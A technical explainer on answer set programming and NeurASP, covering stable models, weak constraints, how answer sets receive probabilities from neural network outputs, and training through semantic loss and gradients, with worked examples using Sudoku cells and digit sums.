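# NeurASP and answer set programming as a way to impose rules on neural network outputs

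## Answer set programming and the outputs of a neural network

Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic language in which people state a problem as rules and a general-purpose program, the solver, searches for solutions. The rules can include defaults, which hold unless something contradicts them, and exceptions. ASP grew out of 1980s research on logic programming and commonsense reasoning. *What Is Answer Set Programming?* (Lifschitz, 2008) lists several uses of ASP, including a commercial product configurator, a planning and diagnosis system for the Space Shuttle, and the reconstruction of family trees of languages.

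A newer use of answer set programming is to impose rules on the outputs of AI systems. A neural network computes its outputs using numbers fitted to examples, and nothing in that computation forces the outputs to be consistent with one another or with even a simple rule. A solver can check for this consistency if someone writes down the rule and the outputs are converted into facts.

Two groups took up answer set programming (ASP) separately and for different purposes. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023; first presented at a conference in 2020), from Arizona State University, joins a neural network to an answer set program for problems of perception, such as reading the digits in an image of a Sudoku board. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), from the universities of L'Aquila and Bari in Italy, uses ASP to decide whether a customer-service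 chatbot's answer is ethical. That system contains no neural network. Some of its rules come from inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that outputs logical rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi argue for this method over a neural network because people can read the rules, a rule can also serve as the explanation of a verdict, and ethics offers few training examples, but they did not compare their system with a network. Both groups chose ASP in good part because it handles exceptions.

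### Rules, defaults and exceptions

The smallest unit of the language is an atom, a statement such as `man(dilbert)` that is either true or false. A rule joins a head to a body:

```
h :- b1, ..., bm, not c1, ..., not cn.
```

If all the b's hold and the program gives no way to derive any of the c's, then h holds. A rule with an empty body is a fact. The word `not` stands for default negation, which means `not a` holds when the program gives no way to derive `a`. The order of the rules doesn't matter in ASP, whereas in Prolog, an older, related language, moving a line can prevent a program from finishing.

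Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, a primer that began as lecture material in 2009, use this small program:

```
man(dilbert).
husband(X) :- man(X), married(X).
single(X)  :- man(X), not husband(X).
```

The last line is a default: a man counts as single unless the program shows him to be a husband. The line above it supplies the exception. `X` is a variable, and a solver's search works on programs without variables, so a preliminary step, grounding, replaces each rule by its instances for the constants in the program. Here there is only one constant:

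```
man(dilbert).
husband(dilbert) :- man(dilbert), married(dilbert).
single(dilbert)  :- man(dilbert), not husband(dilbert).
```

Adding `woman(alice)` would produce two more instances, which would never apply because nothing in the program makes Alice a man. Real grounders need to discard many such useless instances because a single rule can produce thousands. The Sudoku rule that no number may occur twice in a row takes one line of text, but it involves a row, two different columns and a number, so it has 9 × 9 × 8 × 9 = 5,832 instances. The editors' introduction to a special issue of AI Magazine (2016) names grounding and solving as the two major steps in processing any answer set program.

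### What counts as an answer set

Default negation makes it hard to define what a program means. Whether Dilbert is single depends on what the program cannot derive, which in turn depends on all the other rules, some of which may also contain `not`. In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), Gelfond and Lifschitz resolved this by guessing a complete answer, using it to evaluate each `not`, and then testing whether the rules derive exactly that answer.

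Take a grounded program $P$ and a candidate set of atoms $M$. Two deletions give the reduct $P^M$:

1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom `a` in $M$.
2. Delete every `not a` that remains in the other rules.

The reduct contains no negation, so it has exactly one least model, $LM(P^M)$. To find it, start with the facts and apply the rules until nothing new appears. The candidate is an answer set, or stable model, when this procedure gives back the candidate itself:

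$$M = LM(P^M)$$

For Dilbert, one guess is $M$ = {man, single}, leaving out the argument for brevity. `husband` is not in $M$, so the first step deletes nothing and the second removes `not husband` from the last rule, which becomes `single :- man`. The reduct yields `single` from the fact `man`, but not `husband`, because no rule or fact provides `married`. The result is {man, single}, which matches $M$, so $M$ is an answer set.

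The candidate {man, husband} fails. Because it contains `husband`, the first step deletes the rule for `single`, and the remaining rules yield only `man`. In ordinary logic {man, husband} is a model, since it breaks none of the three rules, but it is not an answer set because nothing justifies `husband`. A solver therefore cannot avoid the default by assuming a marriage for which the program contains no evidence. The same test rules out circular support. If `b` follows only from `c`, and `c` only from `b`, neither can appear in an answer set.

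Add one fact to the program:

```
married(dilbert).
```

The old answer, enlarged to {man, married, single}, no longer passes. Because it doesn't contain `husband`, its reduct keeps `single :- man`, but the reduct now also yields `husband`, which the candidate lacks. The candidate {man, married, husband} passes, because its reduct drops the rule for `single` and the remaining lines yield exactly those three atoms. No other candidate passes. Dilbert is no longer single, although nobody changed or removed a rule. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logics in which it can are called nonmonotonic, and Dyoub and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing ASP, since ethical rules allow exceptions.

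Default negation can also be hazardous, as Lifschitz illustrates with an example from John McCarthy. A bus may cross railway tracks if no train is coming. Written as `cross :- not train`, the rule lets the bus cross whenever the program lacks information about a train. ASP also has strong negation, for facts known to be false, and `cross :- -train` permits crossing only when the program can establish that no train is coming. The difference becomes serious when the facts come from a camera and a neural network, because if the network misses the train, the rule with default negation still permits the crossing.

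A program can have several answer sets or none. If the exception above is changed to `husband(X) :- man(X), not single(X)`, with no mention of marriage, the program has two answer sets, one in which Dilbert is single and one in which he is a husband. The one-line program `p :- not p` has none, because assuming `p` is true removes its only support, while assuming it is false lets the rule derive it. Gelfond and Lifschitz regarded both kinds of program as outside the scope of their definition. About ten years later, other researchers began writing programs with several answer sets on purpose, so that each set represented one solution to a search problem.

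### Choices, constraints and costs

Choice rules generate the alternatives. Lifschitz gives this program:

```
p :- q.
q :- not r.
{s,t} :- p.
```

No rule derives `r`, so `q` holds and `p` follows. The braces allow any combination of `s` and `t`, including neither, so there are four answer sets. Numerical bounds narrow the choice, with `1 {s,t}` requiring at least one of the two and `{s,t} = 1` requiring exactly one.

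A constraint is a rule without a head, and it eliminates every answer set in which its body is true. Adding `:- s, not t.` to the program above removes the answer set that contains `s` without `t` and leaves the other three. Constraints don't require extending the definition, because an ordinary rule can have the same effect. The rule `f :- s, not t, not f.`, where `f` occurs nowhere else, recreates the contradiction of `p :- not p` whenever `s` holds without `t`. In many ASP programs, choice rules generate the candidates, ordinary rules define the necessary terms, and constraints eliminate the bad candidates.

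Some requirements ought to bend. For these the language has weak constraints, which an answer set may break at a stated cost. Calimeri, Faber and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format*, the standard for solver input, give them this form:

```
:~ b1, ..., bn. [w@l, t1, ..., tm]
```

If the body is true, the solver adds the weight `w` to the answer set's total at priority level `l`. It looks for an answer set with the lowest totals, comparing the highest level first, so an improvement at a lower level cannot offset a worse total at a higher one. The terms `t1` to `tm` are labels, which are easy to get wrong because the standard counts identical entries once. If two violated weak constraints have the same weight, level and labels, the solver adds their weight only once.

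### What a classifier puts out

A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one value from a fixed list. For a picture of a handwritten digit the list runs from 0 to 9. The network computes a score $z_j$ for each value, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

People treat a neural network's outputs as probabilities, although a network that assigns 0.9 to its answers is not necessarily right nine times in ten. The tutorial slides *NeurASP = Neural Network + ASP*, from Arizona State University, give an example output of 0.6 for 7, 0.3 for 2 and 0.1 for 9. Software that returns a single answer takes the 7 and discards the rest.

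A Sudoku board calls for 81 such answers at once. The network of Yang and colleagues takes in an image of the board and puts out a table of 81 rows and 10 columns, one row for each cell and one column for each possible content (empty, or a digit from 1 to 9). Each row is a probability distribution of its own. The whole table contains no entry for a combination of cells, so the natural way to get the probability of a combination is to multiply. Suppose two cells lie in the same row of the board and the network gives these numbers:

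| | 1 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cell B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

The most probable value for each cell is 1, but Sudoku's rules don't allow both of these cells to be 1. Multiplying the probabilities still makes this impossible pair the most probable of all, at 0.495. More training may sharpen the probabilities, but the table format still cannot express "one of these is a 1, but not both", because if both cells have some probability of being 1, the product of those probabilities is above zero.

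Small error rates per cell add up over a whole Sudoku board. After Yang and colleagues trained their network on only 15 boards, it read 15% of the test boards without a mistake. A network that read 97.7% of individual cells correctly would do about as well if its errors were independent. The network was undertrained, however. With 25 training boards, it read every test board correctly, though all the images came from one Sudoku generator.

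A constraint against repeated digits detects the pair of 1s. Detection alone is of limited use: if someone enters the two top readings as facts, the program has no answer set, and the solver can report only that the board is impossible. To get a repair, the program has to receive the alternatives as well:

```
{cell(a,1); cell(a,7)} = 1.
{cell(b,1); cell(b,2)} = 1.
:- cell(a,N), cell(b,N).
:~ cell(a,1). [11@0, a]
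:~ cell(a,7). [230@0, a]
:~ cell(b,1). [60@0, b]
:~ cell(b,2). [80@0, b]
```

The weights are $-100 \ln p$, rounded to whole numbers. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the answer set with the lowest total weight is, up to rounding, the most probable combination that the constraint allows. Reading A as 1 and B as 2 gives a total of 91, while the other permitted pairs give 290 and 310. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (Rader and Russo, 2026) describes the same arrangement in NeurASP, where a more probable value receives a lower weight.

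The repair can still be wrong, because the rule requires only that the two cells differ. Suppose the board shows a 7 in cell A and a 1 in cell B. The raw reading, 1 and 1, had cell B right, but the repaired reading, 1 and 2, has both cells wrong and still satisfies the rule. On a full board, the columns, the boxes and the other digits in the row would expose many such errors.

### Three places where rules can act

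Training can use the rules to adjust the network's weights in favour of outputs that agree with them. This can help when the individual digits are unlabelled and only some consequence of them, such as their sum, is known. After training, the rules remain only through their effect on the weights, so a network that runs without a solver can still put two 1s in the same Sudoku row.

Rules can also act on a finished output before anyone uses it, as in the repair of the two cells. The network does not change, and a solver runs on each new input. The solver's output satisfies every hard constraint in the program, which is a stronger assurance than training gives, though it covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. The Arizona State University slides describe a related device, the shield, for systems that choose actions. One kind of shield gives the system a list of safe actions before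 each decision. Another checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it would violate the specification.

Rules applied to a network's outputs can also infer labels that the network cannot produce. Yang and colleagues take a network that labels objects in a picture and add the default rule that a person is smaller than a car. The default has an exception when one object is nearer the camera than another but takes up less of the picture, because the nearer object must then be smaller. If this shows that a "car" is smaller than a person, the program infers that it is a toy, a category the network does not have. In a second picture, the cars also take up less space than the people but are not nearer the camera, so the default holds and they remain cars.

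The remaining place is a record of a system's behaviour. The facts describe what the system did, such as the question a customer asked, the chatbot's answer and whether evidence supports it, and the rules derive a verdict. This doesn't require access to the system's probabilities, and the system need not be a neural network. It does require a way to turn sentences into facts, including facts that the wording of an answer seldom reveals, such as a lack of supporting evidence. Dyoub and colleagues have a trainer enter example conversations with an ethical evaluation of each response. They intend the resulting rules to guide the chatbot's later replies as well, so the rules used to judge past answers would also screen new ones.

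## How NeurASP assigns probabilities to answer sets

To repair the two Sudoku cells, someone had to compute weights from the network's output and type them into the program. NeurASP instead lets the programmer declare which atoms come from a network. The network supplies their probabilities for each new input, and a formula turns these into a probability for every answer set. Yang and colleagues adopted the idea of treating a network's outputs as probabilities of facts from DeepProbLog, an earlier system. ASP adds its own difficulties because one selection of facts can lead to one answer set, several, or none.

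### From a neural atom to a choice rule

The declaration is called a neural atom and has this form:

```
nn(m(e,t), [v1, ..., vn])
```

Here `nn` is a reserved word and `m` is the name of the network. The term `t` refers to an input, such as an image. A logic program can't hold the pixels, so Python code outside the program maps `t` to the data. The number `e` is how many outputs the network produces, and `v1` to `vn` are the values each output can take. A digit classifier has one output with ten values, and the Sudoku reader has 81 outputs with ten values each. Yang and colleagues also use a network that predicts the shortest path in a graph with 24 edges. It has one output per edge, which is true if the edge belongs to the path and false otherwise.

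For a smaller example, suppose that two images, `a` and `b`, each show a 0, a 1 or a 2, and that the program adds them up:

```
img(a).  img(b).
nn(digit(1,X), [0,1,2]) :- img(X).
addition(A,B,N) :- digit(1,A,N1), digit(1,B,N2), N = N1+N2.
```

The body `img(X)` saves writing a separate neural atom for each image. The grounder has to determine whether this body is true before the solver starts, so whether the program uses a second network can't depend on the first network's output.

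The solver knows nothing about neural atoms. Yang and colleagues therefore define the meaning of the program by replacing each neural atom with ordinary choice rules, one per output:

```
{digit(1,a,0); digit(1,a,1); digit(1,a,2)} = 1.
{digit(1,b,0); digit(1,b,1); digit(1,b,2)} = 1.
```

The 1 in `digit(1,a,0)` is now the index of the output, which here can only be the first. These rules don't include the network's probabilities, which come in later, so the solver can choose a value with a probability near zero as freely as the most probable one.

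Yang and colleagues do not allow an atom that comes from a neural atom to appear in the heads of the other rules. A rule can draw conclusions from `digit(1,a,2)`, and a constraint can eliminate answer sets that contain it, but no rule can derive it. Otherwise a rule could make a value true regardless of the probability the network gave it.

### The probability of one answer set

A total choice selects one value for every output of the network. The small program has 3 × 3 = 9 total choices. A program with two images and all ten digits has 100, the path network has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, and a Sudoku board has $10^{81}$. The selected values act as facts, and the remaining rules then determine the answer sets as in ordinary answer set programming.

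Let $I$ be an answer set and $C$ the total choice it contains. Write $P(c=v)$ for the probability that the network gives to value $v$ of output $c$, and $Num(C)$ for the number of answer sets that contain $C$. Then

$$P(I) = \frac{\prod_{(c=v) \in C} P(c=v)}{Num(C)}$$

and anything that is not an answer set has probability zero. The numerator is the probability of the total choice. The denominator divides it equally among the answer sets that share it.

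For the addition program the denominator is always 1, because two digits have only one sum. Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *dPASP*, a description of another system that joins neural networks to ASP, point to a large class of programs for which the same holds. If a program has no constraints and no atom depends on itself through a `not`, each total choice leads to exactly one model. The division matters for programs outside this class, such as this simplified version of one of theirs, about a woman called Anna:

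```
0.4::stressed.
nap  :- not stressed, not work.
work :- not nap.
```

The first line makes Anna stressed with probability 0.4. If she is stressed, she can't nap, and she works in the only answer set. If she isn't, she works in one of two answer sets and naps in the other. These two split the remaining 0.6 equally, so the probability that she naps is 0.3 and the probability that she works is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

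The program contains no information about how often Anna naps when she is unstressed, so the 0.3 comes entirely from the convention of equal division. Geh and colleagues object that this convention rests on an unjustified assumption, gives each answer set little probability when there are many, and mixes uncertainty estimated from data with uncertainty left open by the rules. Their system can instead report bounds. The lower bound adds up the probabilities of the total choices whose answer sets all contain the atom, and the upper bound adds up those of the total choices with at least one answer set that contains it. Although a range is less convenient than a single number, the program supports only a probability between 0 and 0.6 for a nap and between 0.4 and 1 for work.

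The division can also change which answer set is most probable. The total choice in which Anna is unstressed has probability 0.6, against 0.4 for the one in which she is stressed. But the 0.6 is split between two answer sets, at 0.3 each, so the most probable single answer set has Anna stressed. A solver that minimises weak constraints with weights based on $-\ln p$ would pick one of the unstressed answer sets instead, because those weights don't include the division.

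NeurASP's software does not fully follow this formula. Rader and Russo reprint the function from the original code that computes an answer set's probability. It multiplies the network's probabilities but does not divide by the number of answer sets that share the same total choice. For Anna it would give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6. The omission makes no difference in the digit and card tasks that Rader and Russo ran, where each total choice has one answer set. It could matter to anyone who writes a program with choices of its own and assumes the software follows the published definition.

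### Two images and their sum

Suppose the network gives image A probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and gives image B 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplication gives the probabilities of the nine answer sets:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| A = 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| A = 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Now suppose that someone knows the sum of the two digits but not the digits themselves. In NeurASP such knowledge is an observation, written as one or more constraints:

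```
:- not addition(a,b,1).
```

This eliminates every answer set in which the sum is not 1. The probability of an observation $O$ is the total probability of the answer sets that satisfy it:

$$P(O) = \sum_{I \models O} P(I)$$

Two answer sets remain, (0,1) and (1,0), so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.06 + 0.42 = 0.48. The goal of training is to increase this probability. For a set of training examples, NeurASP multiplies the probabilities of the separate observations.

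The 0.48 measures how well the network's output agrees with the known sum. Dividing each pair's probability by 0.48 gives its conditional probability given that sum. The pair (1,0) gets 0.42 / 0.48 = 87.5%, and (0,1) gets the other 12.5%. The network assigned a 70% probability to A being a 1 and 60% to B being a 0. Given the sum, both probabilities rise to 87.5%.

Here the observation only strengthened the network's first guesses, but a sum of 2 would overturn one of them. The possible pairs would be (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0), whose probabilities total 0.29, so (1,1) would have a probability of 0.21 / 0.29, or about 72%. The probability that B is 1 would rise from 30% to 72%, and the probability that B is 0, the network's first guess, would fall from 60% to 21%.

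### Multiplying as if the outputs were independent

Taking the product in the formula means treating the network's outputs as independent. Geh and colleagues state the same assumption for their system, in which a total choice represents a set of fully independent random variables.

The independence assumption applies only given the network's input. The Sudoku network takes in the whole board, so the pixels of one cell can still affect the probabilities for another. The rules can also create dependence. The reading of A gives no information about B when their sum is unknown, but if the sum is known to be 1, then A is a 1 exactly when B is a 0.

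Multiplying the probabilities ignores any dependence between the network's uncertainty about one image and its uncertainty about another. Suppose both images come from one writer, whose 1s and 7s look alike, and the network gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 7. Suppose also that the two images are so similar that they must show the same digit. The sum is then 2 or 14, with equal probability. Multiplication gives 0.25 to each of the four pairs, so the program computes a probability of 0.5 for a sum of 8, which can't occur. A constraint that the two digits are equal would remove the error, but someone would have to know about the similarity to add it, because the network's outputs can't represent it, as with the Sudoku cells.

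### Total choices with no answer set

The probabilities of all answer sets should add up to 1. Each total choice's probability is divided equally among its answer sets, so if it has three, each gets a third. The sum is therefore 1 as long as every total choice has at least one answer set. Yang and colleagues published the formula in 2020 without requiring this condition. They require it in the 2023 version of their paper and call a program that meets it coherent. Geh and colleagues call the condition consistency and note that most frameworks for probabilistic logic need it.

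NeurASP's Sudoku program does not meet this condition. The program itself bans repeated digits, so a total choice that puts two 1s in the same row has no answer set to which its probability can be assigned. In the earlier example with two cells, A and B, the forbidden pair of 1s has probability 0.495, so the probabilities of the three permitted pairs add up to only 0.505.

The paper's appendix gives the learning algorithms step by step, and none of the steps corrects for the lost probability. The main algorithm uses the solver clingo to find every answer set that satisfies both the program and the observation. Total choices without an answer set never appear in the resulting list, and the later steps use the probabilities of the listed answer sets without rescaling them. The function that Rader and Russo reprint doesn't rescale anything either.

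A second algorithm in the appendix draws a value for each output at random, according to the network's probabilities, and uses clingo to find the resulting answer sets. It discards any draw with no answer set and continues until the sample is large enough. Discarding these draws has the same effect as dividing by the total probability of the draws that have answer sets. For the two cells, the reading 1 and 2 would make up about 80% of the sample, although the formula gives it a probability of 0.405. The algorithm also keeps every answer set from a successful draw, so it does not divide by $Num(C)$.

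Explicit division by the remaining probability would give these results:

| Reading of A and B | By the formula | Divided by 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | no answer set | no answer set |
| 1 and 2 | 0.405 | 0.802 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.055 | 0.109 |
| 7 and 2 | 0.045 | 0.089 |

Dividing by the total doesn't change the order of the readings, so a program that only needs the most probable permitted reading can skip this step. The division turns 0.405, the probability that the network's independent outputs produce this reading, into 0.802, the probability of the reading given that the board obeys the rules. Most people would want to see 0.802 beside a repaired answer. The total of 0.505 is also useful, because a low total means that much of the network's probability lies on impossible boards.

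The division could harm training. Suppose the ban on repeated digits is the only thing known about an image. Training without the division raises the 0.505 by moving probability away from the forbidden pair. Dividing changes the quantity to maximise to 0.505 / 0.505, which is 1 however badly the network does, so the network would learn nothing from the rule.

Moving the bans from the program into the observation, which may contain any constraints, solves the problem for the two cells. All four pairs then have an answer set, so the program is coherent, and the observation has probability 0.505. On a full board, however, the program also fills in the empty cells. With the bans in the program, a reading of the board that has exactly one solution keeps its whole probability. With the bans in the observation, each empty cell can hold any of nine digits, so a reading with 50 empty cells has $9^{50}$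 answer sets, and its one correct solution receives only $1/9^{50}$ of the reading's probability. A rival reading with 51 empty cells and one solution would lose a further factor of nine. The probabilities therefore depend on where the programmer puts a constraint, even when the permitted boards are the same.

The system by Geh and colleagues can instead use a logic with a third truth value, undefined, so a total choice that leads to a contradiction still has a model.

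### Circuits in DeepProbLog, a solver in NeurASP

DeepProbLog, released in 2018, extends ProbLog, a probabilistic language based on Prolog, with neural networks. It also treats network outputs as probabilities of facts, and it would compute the same 0.48 for the two images. DeepProbLog does this by compiling the logic into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that takes the network's probabilities as inputs, whereas NeurASP uses clingo to list the answer sets and then calculates the probability from that list.

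An example from Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, shows why compilation takes some work. An alarm should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the probability of a burglary from video, and another estimates the probability of an earthquake from a seismic sensor. Say the estimates are 0.1 and 0.2. Adding them gives 0.3, which counts the case of both events twice. The compiler has to find a form in which the alternatives exclude each other, such as "a burglary, or no burglary but an earthquake". That form translates directly into arithmetic:

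$$0.1 + (1 - 0.1) \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

Building such a circuit is the slow step. Once it exists, new network outputs need only another pass through the same additions and multiplications. Yang and colleagues found that DeepProbLog took much longer than NeurASP on the digit-sum task because it built a new circuit for every pair of images at every step. They did not claim that NeurASP is faster in general, and they expected circuits to work better on other problems. Listing answer sets also becomes slow when there are many of them.

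NeurASP uses a solver partly because two earlier attempts, described in Yang's *Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks* (2020), took too long to run. The first prototype used LPMLN, a probabilistic extension of ASP in which any rule can carry a weight, but its learning method was too slow even for adding two digits. Another attempt translated answer set programs into propositional logic and then into the kind of circuit that DeepProbLog uses, but this compilation took time exponential in the number of atoms. NeurASP came from restricting LPMLN to a simpler fragment that still allowed the full range of ASP rules.

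### What the rules can express

That range is the main reason to prefer NeurASP where speed doesn't decide the matter. Defaults with exceptions, such as the rule that a person is smaller than a car, carry over from ASP unchanged. So do aggregates, which count or add up over a set of atoms. The path program uses one to reject any path that branches:

```
:- X=0..15, #count{Y: sp(X,Y)} >= 3.
```

The graph has 16 nodes, numbered 0 to 15, and `sp(X,Y)` means that the path runs between `X` and `Y`. The constraint eliminates any answer set in which the path runs between a node and three or more of its neighbours. Without an aggregate, the programmer would have to write out the condition for combinations of neighbours.

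NeurASP programs express optimisation through weak constraints. In the path program, `:~ sp(X,g,true). [1,X]` adds a penalty of 1 for every edge on the path, so the answer sets with the lowest total penalty contain the shortest paths. The probability formula has no term for these penalties and applies to every answer set, optimal or not. A weak constraint therefore affects the probability of an observation only if the solver first discards the non-optimal answer sets.

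The two systems also differ in what they accept as a training example. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepProbLog needs a single atom, such as "the sum is 1". An observation in NeurASP can be any set of constraints, including that the sum is not 3 or that the first digit is larger than the second.

The 2023 appendix adds probabilities that come from no network. A probabilistic rule lists the possible values of something together with a fixed probability for each, and a neural atom then becomes shorthand for a group of such rules whose probabilities the network fills in. Yang and colleagues illustrate the plain kind with a biased coin:

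```
0.1: head.
win :- head.
~win :- not win.
```

The player wins with probability 0.1. Such rules let a programmer combine a network's output with a known rate of failure. If one in ten of the recorded sums were worthless, the programmer could add `0.9: reliable.` to the program for the two images and weaken the observation to `:- reliable, not addition(a,b,1).` The observation's probability would then be 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.532, because the constraint excludes no answer sets when the record is unreliable. This extension attaches probabilities to the listed values and treats the other rules as certain, so a programmer who is unsure of a rule has to add an atom like `reliable` to express the doubt.

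Derkinderen and colleagues divide systems that combine networks with logic by how they use a rule. In one group a rule is a constraint. For the alarm, three networks would estimate burglary, earthquake and alarm separately, and training would penalise estimates that contradict the rule. In the other group a rule is a definition. There is no network for the alarm, and the program computes it:

```
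alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The computed alarm always agrees with the other two atoms, whereas the three trained networks may still contradict one another. But the computed alarm can be wrong, because it stays off if the network misses the burglar.

NeurASP belongs to both groups, since the rule for `addition` is a definition and the Sudoku bans are constraints. Derkinderen and colleagues describe constraints as soft because they are considering systems where the rules act only through a penalty during training. A NeurASP constraint is hard as long as the solver runs, and it becomes soft in their sense when someone trains a network with the rules and then uses it without the solver.

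## Training a network through the rules

In ordinary classifier training, someone labels each image, and software adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability $p$ that the network gives to the labelled value. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for one image. The loss is 0.36 when $p$ is 0.7 and zero when $p$ is 1. A NeurASP observation usually contains less information than a label. For example, if we know only that two digits add up to 1, we don't know which image shows the 1. Semantic loss extends cross-entropy from a single label to any statement about the outputs.

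### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from a network whose outputs are each true or false. Let $p_i$ be the probability that output $i$ is true, and let $\alpha$ be a logical formula about the outputs. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is

$$L(\alpha, p) = -\ln \sum_{x \models \alpha} \; \prod_{i \text{ true in } x} p_i \prod_{i \text{ false in } x} (1 - p_i)$$

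The sum runs over every assignment $x$ that satisfies $\alpha$, and it equals the probability of satisfying $\alpha$ if each output were drawn independently. For the two images with a known sum of 1, the corresponding probability was 0.48, so the loss is $-\ln 0.48 = 0.73$. A known sum of 2 had a probability of 0.29, which gives a loss of 1.24. NeurASP maximises the probability of an observation, which is the same as minimising this loss with answer sets in place of satisfying assignments.

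Xu and colleagues derive the definition from a list of axioms and prove that it is the only function that satisfies them all, up to a constant factor. One axiom makes the loss for a single labelled fact equal to cross-entropy. Another is that a stricter formula can't have a lower loss, so equivalent formulas have the same loss even if they are written differently. This is only partly true of NeurASP, where moving a constraint from the program to the observation can change the result.

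In practice Xu and colleagues add the new loss to the old one:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{existing loss} + w \times \text{semantic loss}$$

The weight $w$ is tuned on separate data. The simplest formula requires exactly one value per image to be true. It was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with all but 100 of the training labels removed. The network alone read 78.5% of the test digits correctly, and with semantic loss on the unlabelled images it read 98.4%. With all the labels in place, the extra term made no real difference (99.34% without it and 99.36% with it).

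The "exactly one value" rule is obvious for a digit, but it helped so much because it pushes the network towards a definite answer on every unlabelled image. The formula treats the ten values as separate yes-or-no outputs. If a network gives two of them 0.5 each, independent draws produce exactly one true value only half the time, and the loss is 0.69. The loss reaches zero only when one value has a probability of 1. Xu and colleagues also tried an older term that rewards confidence without using logic, and it reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from confidence.

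A rule requiring exactly one value per output would not help train a network in NeurASP, because NeurASP's choice rules already select exactly one. The probability of satisfying the rule is always 1, so the loss is always zero. Training requires an observation that rules out some combinations of values, such as a sum.

### From answer sets to weights

For each training example, the main algorithm of Yang and colleagues works as follows:

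1. Run the network on the example's inputs to get the output probabilities.
2. Give clingo the program together with the observation, and have it list every answer set that satisfies both.
3. Compute the probability of each answer set from the network's outputs, and add these up to get $P(O)$.
4. Compute how fast $\ln P(O)$ would rise or fall with each output probability. These slopes form the gradient.
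5. Pass the gradient back through the network by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight affects the outputs, and move every weight a small step in the direction that raises $\ln P(O)$.

The algorithm repeats this for all examples, usually several times over. One complete pass through the examples is an epoch.

A solver is an odd thing to put in the middle of this, because training normally needs a smooth function and a solver's output jumps from one list of answer sets to another. The trick is that the list doesn't depend on the weights. The program and the observation determine it, and the network's numbers enter only afterwards, in a formula made of sums and products. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathbf{p}$ for the output probabilities, the calculation splits in two:

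$$\frac{\partial \ln P(O)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ln P(O)}{\partial \mathbf{p}} \times \frac{\partial \mathbf{p}}{\partial \theta}$$

PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, handles the second factor. NeurASP has to supply the first, and Proposition 1 in the paper is the formula for it. For each value $u$ that output $c$ can take, let $R_u$ be the total of $P(I)/P(c=u)$ over the answer sets $I$ that fit the observation and give $c$ the value $u$. If $p$ is the probability that $c$ has value $v$, then

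$$\frac{\partial \ln P(O)}{\partial p} = \frac{R_v - \sum_{u \neq v} R_u}{P(O)}$$

The formula divides the probability of each answer set that fits the observation by the probability of the value it gives to $c$, which leaves the probability of the rest of that answer set. It adds this result if the value is $v$ and subtracts it otherwise, then divides the total by the probability of the observation. Answer sets that contain $v$ therefore push the probability of $v$ up, and those that contain a rival value push it down.

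The formula requires $P(O)$ to be above zero. If someone mistypes the sum of two digits as 19, no answer set fits, so $P(O)$ is zero and the gradient would involve a division by zero.

### The gradient for one image

In the two-image example, the network gives image A probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and image B 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a known sum of 1, two answer sets fit. The pair (0,1) has probability 0.06, and dividing by the 0.2 for A = 0 leaves 0.3. The pair (1,0) has probability 0.42, and dividing by the 0.7 for A = 1 leaves 0.6. The formula therefore gives image A these slopes:

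- digit 0: (0.3 − 0.6) / 0.48 = −0.625
- digit 1: (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.48 = +0.625
- digit 2: (0 − 0.3 − 0.6) / 0.48 = −1.875

These values differ from the ordinary partial derivatives of $\ln P(O)$, and for digit 0 even the sign is different. Since $P(O)$ is 0.3 times the first probability plus 0.6 times the second, the ordinary derivatives are 0.3 / 0.48 = 0.625, 0.6 / 0.48 = 1.25, and 0 for digit 2, which appears in neither answer set.

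The difference comes from a step in the proof. Yang and colleagues reason that when the probability of one value rises, the others must fall, and they let each of the others fall by the full amount. This is correct for an output with two values but not for one with three. If the probability of digit 0 rises by 0.01, the probabilities of digits 1 and 2 must fall by a total of 0.01, but in the proof each falls by 0.01.

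The error turns out to be nearly harmless. A network can't change its probabilities one at a time, because the softmax computes them all from the scores $z_j$ and keeps their total at 1. If $g_j$ is the slope for the probability $p_j$, the slope for the score is

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(O)}{\partial z_j} = p_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k p_k\, g_k \Big)$$

Applied to both sets of slopes, this gives:

| Digit of image A | Probability | Slope by Proposition 1 | Ordinary slope | Score slope by Proposition 1 | Ordinary score slope |
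|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.625 | 0.625 | −0.150 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 1.250 | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1.875 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.100 |

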